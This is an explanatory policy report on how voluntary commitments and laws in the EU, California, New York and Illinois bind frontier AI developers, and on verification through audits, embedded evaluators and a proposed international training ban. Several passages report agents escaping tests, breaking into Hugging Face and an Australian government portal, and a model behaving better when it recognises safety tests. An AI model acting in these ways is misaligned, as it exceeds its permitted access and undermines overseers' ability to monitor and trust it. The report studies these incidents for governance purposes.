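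Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), one of the panel's background sheets, shows why this kind of grading is difficult. Its entry for OpenAI includes the company's view that developers should be careful about training a model's written reasoning, because the model may learn to hide what it is doing. In the survey, OpenAI supported this by pointing to its research and to a commitment to keep its models' reasoning easy to monitor. The answer is relevant and probably sincere, but it is a company's description of its own conduct. Grades based on such material reward openness, so a careful company that publishes little will look worse than it is.

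The Institute behind the index has also campaigned for a pause in AI development, and the experts' grades involve judgement. A difference between C+ and C is too small to mean much. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is more informative, because some of the lower-graded companies could plausibly overtake a leader that slowed down.

### Which promises reach the law?

Developers' promises can give lawmakers a model for rules. In 2003 Yudkowsky complained that no advocate of regulation had named a specific rule worth enforcing. Twenty years later Anthropic wrote a policy for itself, eleven other companies adopted similar ones, and lawmakers could see what such a rule might look like. Williams and Freund describe these frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

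Some supporters of the Seoul commitments expected this to happen. In comments published by the UK government, Yoshua Bengio said that the voluntary promises would "obviously" need other regulatory measures alongside them, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, thought they would help prepare the way for national laws. Trying a rule voluntarily first also lets companies fix its flaws without waiting for new legislation, as they could have done with the Institute's 2001 guidelines.

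The other view is that companies keep promises only while they are easy to keep. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories missed a deadline for publishing a document. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. OpenAI also failed to keep its promise of computing power for safety research, if Fortune's sources were right.

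Both views fit the evidence because they describe different promises. The duty to publish a framework spread to a dozen companies and then into law. The duty to stop has weakened, because the company that first adopted it now makes it depend on what its rivals do. The race model would predict this difference, since a company gains little over its rivals by refusing to publish a policy but may lose its lead by stopping alone.

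A law that copied only the promises companies were still keeping would therefore leave out the duty that most needs to apply to every company. Lawmakers can learn from voluntary frameworks how to assess a risk or write a threshold, but they can't expect the companies to have tested a rule that each was afraid to follow alone.

Anthropic accepts much of this. It thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to argue that their systems were safe and whether those arguments were good enough, without creating unnecessary work for small developers. It would like countries that regulate to agree on standards of evidence, so that they don't compete to have the weakest ones. Williams and Freund reviewed the new policy in early 2026 and thought the company was doing less to advocate such rules than it should, given its own argument.

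## Which developers does the law now bind, and whom does it leave out?

Some promises that developers made are now legal duties. The European Union and California require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess the dangers and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors from 2028. These laws apply to a class of developers, whether or not those developers have promised anything. But each law exempts most developers, and all of them would have exempted the Singularity Institute of 2001, which planned to build a self-improving AI.

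### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", highly capable models that could do harm on a large scale. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model normally belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The Commission can also add a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

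*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, then requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

A developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice. The Commission published one in July 2025, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The four duties still bind Meta, which has to convince the Commission that it meets them in some other way, whereas a company that refused to sign the Seoul commitments didn't have to explain its refusal to anyone.

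The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this threat is new in connection with actual incidents.

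In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies filed incident reports but that her officials learned of some cases from the press. She also described testing by outside experts as a legal duty for very capable models. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't mention outsiders. The expectation of outside testing comes from the code of practice, so a company that hasn't signed the code might argue that its own staff can do the work.

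### California

California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

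A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means the risk that its models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

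Frontier developers below the revenue line have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report serious dangers.

Under the law, California can punish a developer for breaking the promises in its safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and can replace those promises with weaker ones. It has only to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. The law had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026.

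The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if the deception substantially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty under this law to report it.

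Earlier drafts of the bill were stronger. One would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, but it was originally $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million.

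According to a California State Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups opposed it, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic's support fits the strategic case for a common standard. A company that already publishes a framework loses little from a law that requires one, and it gains if its rivals have to do the same work.

California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026, but neither puts a safety duty on developers. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI models, and takes effect on 1 January, according to a California State Senate press release. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. California will still not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

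### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and applies to models developed, deployed or operated in the state, as IRMI explains. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

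Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Officials can therefore correct some details without a new statute, which partly answers Yudkowsky's old worry that a law could lock in an outdated theory.

Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, which is generally similar to the other two laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is that large frontier developers will have to pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met the law's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that employees can report dangers anonymously and must receive monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. New York's law does not protect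 whistleblowers.

| Law | Whom it binds | What they must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering a model with systemic risk in the EU, normally one above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and obey a framework, publish risk summaries, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
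| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same classes, for models with a link to New York | Much the same, without whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same classes | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | The attorney general enforces it; failing to file a disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day |

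Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* is the source for the Illinois daily penalty. Wilson Sonsini points out that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so members of the public can't sue developers under it.

### Washington, Beijing and London

The United States has no national law of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Its first version would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

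*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan also wants audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new ones with little human involvement. The Institute worried about something close to this in 2001. A federal law could also reach developers in states that have passed no law of their own. Utah considered a bill with the same thresholds as California's, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

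China mostly regulates AI services offered to the public. Under rules from 2023, a company offering generative AI to people in mainland China is responsible for what the system produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public. The United Kingdom still had no statute on frontier developers in the autumn of 2026, and its government was testing models by agreement with the companies.

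### Does any of these laws require safety research?

The European and American laws require developers to take precautions and make disclosures, but none requires them to do safety research as such. Developers don't have to spend a set share of their budget on it, discover anything, or share their methods with rivals. European law comes closest, because its tests must reflect the state of the art, so a developer has to keep up with what researchers elsewhere have learned.

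California's law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support research into safe AI, but only if the legislature funds it. Taxpayers, not developers, would pay for it.

The laws also differ over how much risk a developer may take. In California, a developer's framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one, but the state doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Europe requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can intervene if it thinks they haven't done enough. Of these four laws, Europe's therefore comes closest to requiring developers to keep the risk acceptable or wait.

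### A speed or a total

Hibbard's 2003 limit was a speed, 10^15 operations a second, which a single high-end AI chip now roughly reaches. The European and American thresholds are totals. They add up all the operations used to train a model, however long that takes. To reach the European total, a machine at Hibbard's limit would need

10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds

or about 317 years. Developers get there sooner by using many chips at once.

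| Chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second | Time to reach 10^25 (EU) | Time to reach 10^26 (US states) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317 years | 3,170 years |
| 1,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

These times hold only if every chip runs at full speed. In real training, chips might run at a third to a half of that speed, so the work would take two or three times as long.

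A limit on computing speed applies to a machine before anyone has trained anything on it. Inspectors can look for large machines without knowing what their owners intend, and the limit also covers someone who buys one to run a stolen model. But a limit of 10^15 operations a second would now cover huge numbers of harmless users, including a hospital with one AI chip for reading scans. It could also miss a group that linked many slower computers, which is why Hibbard wanted monitors inside the chips.

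A threshold based on the total computation used in training does not cover the hospital, because it attaches the duty to a particular model. The total is the same whether the developer used one data centre or a thousand scattered computers. A developer may not know the exact figure until training ends, but California's definition also covers anyone who has started training and intends to exceed the threshold.

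However, a training total excludes the computing power people use afterwards. A finished model may solve harder problems if it has more time, and its owner can run thousands of copies together. A limit on computing speed would at least reflect the size of the machine those copies run on.

Efficient training is a bigger gap. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion parameters active at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate allows six operations for each active parameter and token:

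6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, although the model competed with some of the best of its time. The Commission could designate such a model anyway, but California's definition includes no equivalent power.

Developers can also save computing power through distillation, training a small model on the answers of a large one. The RAISE Act as first signed covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended definition depends on the 10^26 figure.

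### Who falls outside

| Group | European Union | American state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | Covered if their model has systemic risk, whatever their revenue | Outside below 10^26 operations; above it, lighter duties if revenue is $500 million or less |
| Universities | Outside if the model is only for scientific research | In practice outside, because few could afford to reach the threshold |
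| Open-source groups | Excused some paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk | Covered above the threshold, but usually far below it |
| Developers in other countries | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | New York requires a link to the state |
| Models kept for internal use | Disputed | California and Illinois require large developers' frameworks to cover them |
| Armed forces | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes are outside | Lawful federal activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk |

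Someone who downloads a powerful open model and removes its safeguards would usually not be bound by the law either. California counts a developer as a frontier developer only if it has itself used the required computing power, and adapting a model takes a tiny fraction of that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise treats people who modify a model as its provider only in exceptional cases.

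The row on internal use may matter most, because developers increasingly use their own models for AI research before anyone else sees them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's FAQ says that internal use can count as putting a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others. The Commission's earlier *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the exception for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It is still unclear how these rules apply to a model used only to help build its successor.

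This became a practical dispute in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts thought the Act didn't apply, while a Commission official argued that it could if a model broke out and affected the EU market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase presumably refers to planned trials. Article 55 supports the official better, because it requires developers to reduce risks including those that arise from a model's development. If the experts are right, a developer could cause a disaster in Europe with an unreleased model without breaking any of the Act's rules for developers.

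California handles internal use more clearly, but its revenue test creates another gap. After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By the following spring it had raised about $3 billion. If a company like that trained a model above 10^26 operations and had no revenue, California would require it to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to write a framework or tell the state about the risks of internal use. The company wouldn't have to publish anything about the model until releasing it. Yet the Institute was worried about just this kind of developer, because it is trying directly to build a machine smarter than people.

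### Should small developers be exempt?

The simplest reason to exempt small developers is cost. Writing a framework, running tests and hiring an auditor cost much the same for any company. If compliance cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 40% for one earning $5 million. The smaller company might give up, leaving the large developers with less competition. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

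*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a related argument by Matt Schruers, who heads an American technology trade group, that laws that differ from state to state cost small businesses most. He may be right about AI laws in general, but frontier laws put nearly all their duties on companies with over half a billion dollars in revenue. His argument also favours a single national rule, which could be strict.

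The case for exempting researchers is partly about freedom. A scientist who needs official approval for an experiment may not try it, and some of those experiments would make AI safer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, which explains the purpose of the European exemptions, refers to freedom of science and the need not to undermine research. But a model can be dangerous even if its makers only want to study it. Biologists also have academic freedom, but they still need permission and a secure laboratory to work with the deadliest viruses.

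In the race model, exempting a team too far behind to threaten the leader made no difference, which gives the exemptions some further support. A threshold near the frontier binds the developers most likely to win the race and exempts the rest.

But a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not a rival has a better one. Suppose that improved methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and 10^24 in about four and a half. The Commission estimated in 2024 that training a model with 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros. At those prices, the 10^24 model would cost a few million, and cheaper chips would reduce that further. Its developer would be well below every threshold, even though the model would have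 the same dangerous ability as those that had brought today's largest companies under the law.

Addressing these two dangers requires opposite changes to the threshold. To follow the frontier, lawmakers should raise it as the leading developers use more computing power. To keep covering models above a fixed level of danger, they should lower it as training becomes more efficient. Under Article 51, the Commission can change the European figure to reflect better algorithms and the state of the art. California's figure is in the statute, so the legislature would have to change it. In its findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass another law.

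One argument for the exemptions is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models, so the covered companies would give everyone else a few years' warning. Governments could use that time to improve vaccines or repair vulnerable software. This is a reasonable argument for exempting small developers now, provided the covered companies report what they find and somebody acts on it. It is weaker for a system that could escape human control, since nobody knows how to prepare a defence against that.

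A better rule would separate the duty to check for danger from the more expensive duties. Any developer above a low compute threshold could run a short set of standard tests, which a government institute could supply for free. Only developers whose models showed dangerous abilities would need a full framework and an audit, whatever their revenue. Companies with billions in investment would therefore no longer be exempt just because they had no sales. A university or start-up with a harmless model would lose perhaps a few days to testing. The rule would also have to apply before internal use, since a model can do harm before its release. The European Commission's power to designate models by ability is a step in this direction, but the Commission can only designate models it knows about.

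## How could anyone check that every developer complies?

To enforce a common standard, outsiders have to find every developer, see what each one is doing and judge whether that work is safe. Governments can probably find the largest developers today, and a few outside evaluators have begun working inside two of them. Nobody can yet show that a very capable AI is safe. The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, once doubted that anyone could enforce such a law, but has since drafted the most complete scheme for binding every developer.

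### Finding the developers

The simplest method is registration, where the law requires anyone who trains a model above some threshold to notify an office that keeps a list. This works for companies that sell their products openly, but they are easy to find anyway, and a developer that wants to stay unknown won't register.

To find a developer, a government can look for its hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from only a few suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, suggests combining supply-chain records, compulsory reports from chip owners, data on electricity use, intelligence work and inspections of suspicious sites.

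A hidden project also needs skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world could contribute to this research, so an agency could interview many of them and protect those who report a secret project. This should work better against a company than against a government, which can imprison an informant.

Better algorithms make the hardware harder to find because a project needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. Regulators can plan for a steady decline, but some advances are sudden and could come without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the requirement about sevenfold, which is nearly two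 years of ordinary progress.

Distributed training, in which a developer splits the work among many small sites, causes a similar problem, because an inspector looking for one huge building would miss it. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, they would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which the draft bans training. A hundred sets of 16 working together perfectly would take a week, and the chips would cost $50 million. Slow connections between the sites would make the training take considerably longer.

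For now, the leading developers rely on enormous data centres, so governments can find the companies most likely to build AGI first. They are much less likely to find a small project with an unusually efficient method, such as the one Goertzel hopes to build.

### What companies report about themselves

Even after a regulator finds a developer, most of its information still comes from the developer's own reports. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often reveal things that embarrass the company. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic, which has its own safety policy, wrote a separate framework to satisfy California's law.

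Even an honest company can report only what it has noticed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI didn't learn of this until August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the case as part of a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

A legal deadline could shorten only the second delay, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident. To shorten the first, somebody has to watch the agents more closely, and a company that fears bad news has little reason to look for it. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company had 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. If he is right, the Australian case was not unusual.

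An independent auditor can compare a company's account with the evidence behind it, and Illinois will require such audits of large developers from 2028. Some companies already allow similar checks. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. This is the closest thing so far to a common inspection, but it didn't include xAI or the Chinese developers.

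The timing of an audit matters too. Outside testers have often examined only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Some of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the model won't reveal those.

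### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more continuous kind of check in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that progress had to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with motives similar to the attackers' but greater abilities could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

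He didn't want to halt training. He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had, and he proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it permanently, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
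3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard those would be to verify.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and called on governments to require it of other companies. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He saw this step as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. As in the race models, such verification would make rivals more willing to hold back.

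Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted evaluators on different terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe Anthropic's arrangement with METR. OpenAI named the four organisations it chose in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, explained its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

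| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees |
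| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto a report but can remove information in narrow, agreed categories | OpenAI can ask for confidential details to come out, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| If the company withholds something | METR can say whether it thinks this was justified | Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These terms come from a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was glad the pilot was happening but thought it fell well short of Altman's pledge.

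The other three projects at OpenAI are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks sounds like contract work.

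Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the outside teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the objection is sound. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects can find serious problems, but can't rule out others elsewhere. Apollo has the right to describe these limits, so it can at least warn readers not to assume there are no other problems.

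Anthropic's terms are clearly better, but the heavy redactions in METR's October study of the company show how much it can still withhold. According to CNA, Reuters had reported that both companies sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Both also choose their evaluators. The comparison with banking fails on this point, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its official supervisor.

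Trained evaluators are also scarce. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and so much material that AI agents did much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. At six evaluators each, the twelve companies with published safety frameworks would need 72 people. Those companies could easily pay for them, but they also compete to hire people with the same skills.

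In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and the overall pace of development. Such a law could stop companies from seeking lenient terms, particularly if a public body chose the evaluators. Mowshowitz agrees with most of the proposal but thinks Amodei still has to explain how tests and audits would have real consequences.

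### Can evaluators tell whether a system is safe?

In 2001 Yudkowsky compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring modular code, because in both cases an inspector could check that the work looked right but not that the programmers understood what they were doing. Inspection is now harder still, because the AI may behave well only while it is being inspected.

Testers at Anthropic and two outside organisations found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often recognised safety tests and behaved unusually well afterwards. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model openly showed this awareness about 13% of the time. Anthropic then looked inside the model for patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. When researchers suppressed these patterns, its responses mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases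 it misbehaved more.

Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of the tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test prompted the model to draw on its principles, and saw no sign of deliberate deception. But the company couldn't rule out that the model's low rate of deception in tests was partly due to recognising that it was being tested. A regulator relying only on the test scores would have been too optimistic by an unknown amount.

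Tests can miss rare failures even without this effect. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. A thousand tests would miss it about 90% of the time, yet customers who gave it a million tasks would see about 100 failures.

Apollo's work at OpenAI shows how an evaluator might combine several kinds of evidence. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether hard tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. The last question matters most because, if a model can plan subversion without leaving any sign, finding no signs in the training records or the tests is only weak evidence that the model isn't subversive.

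Malo Bourgon, who now runs MIRI, said on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that researchers can't yet look into an AI model and make sense of the structures that have formed there. The work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that they can do a little better, since researchers found something relevant inside the model and changed its behaviour, but they still can't tell what its goals are by looking inside it.

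So current evaluations only partly answer the 2001 objection. Outsiders with enough access can check whether a company ran its tests, guarded its model against theft and stopped when it had promised to. They can also show that a model is dangerous if they catch it doing something dangerous. But neither they nor the developer can show that a very capable model is safe. In 2001 Yudkowsky preferred to have knowledgeable people judge each project freely, and embedded evaluators come fairly close to this. But he assumed that such people could recognise a safe design.

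### An agreement to stop everyone

Scher and colleagues would avoid this problem by limiting how much training anyone can do, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge an AI's goals. Their draft agreement would prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of intellectual work, until somebody could build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible and be the first members of its governing council.

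| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the training compute at which European law normally imposes its strictest duties on AI models. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly three times the permitted amount, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

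To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continual physical access to tell whether the chips were running an old model or training a new one. Later, tamper-resistant monitors in the chips could do some of this checking, much as Hibbard suggested in 2003.

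The draft would also restrict research. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, in a little over four years 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today. People could then train such a model without asking permission. The coalition would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or violations harder to detect. It would interview researchers, protect informants, and look for unfamiliar methods in the training it allowed, since these would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

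Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues don't name these means here, but they cite past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements, so they may include sabotage or force.

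The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them only after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Before anyone built one, the world would also need strong protections against misuse and a cautious AI project under global supervision.

### Why did the Institute change its mind?

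In 2001 Yudkowsky feared that legislators would outlaw the designs he considered safe. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body", so they don't think there is a safe design to outlaw. The Institute still doubts that officials could recognise a safe AI, but it now supports regulation because officials can count chips without understanding an AI's goals.

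The Institute's view of the technical problem has changed even more. Yudkowsky once expected Friendliness to add at most 10% to a project's work, because he assumed programmers would write the AI's goals themselves. Scher and colleagues point out that developers now train systems they can't fully understand and can't simply give them a chosen set of goals. They don't expect anyone to solve the alignment problem before superintelligence arrives. The Institute now hopes a ban would allow time to find a solution, whereas in 2001 a ban might have delayed one that seemed close.

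Persuasion also worked less well than the Institute had hoped. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and similar warnings by Altman and Elon Musk, all of whom lead companies that are trying to build the technology anyway. Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. The Institute's 2001 policy relied on developers being careful once they understood the danger, but many now say they understand it and keep competing. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, which only a rule that binds everyone can solve.

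They acknowledge that a ban is usually a poor way to deal with a dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could cause human extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable. Yudkowsky's old objection that cheaper computing would eventually defeat a ban still applies. They accept that ordinary home computers could become dangerous if algorithms keep improving, which is their main reason for restricting research.

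### Would it work, and what would it cost?

The most obvious danger is a secret project, which would have no careful rival to overtake if everybody else had stopped. Scher and colleagues reply that the coalition must therefore find old chips as well as new ones. Hidden chips are dangerous if there are enough of them to train a superintelligence, however small their share of the world's total. They wouldn't rely on countries to declare their own chips, because China and America would each assume the other was hiding some.

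Destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, since a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips and factories so that people could continue to use existing AI. They admit that it's hard to predict how well the monitoring would work. World leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to decide whether to abandon the agreement and race against that project.

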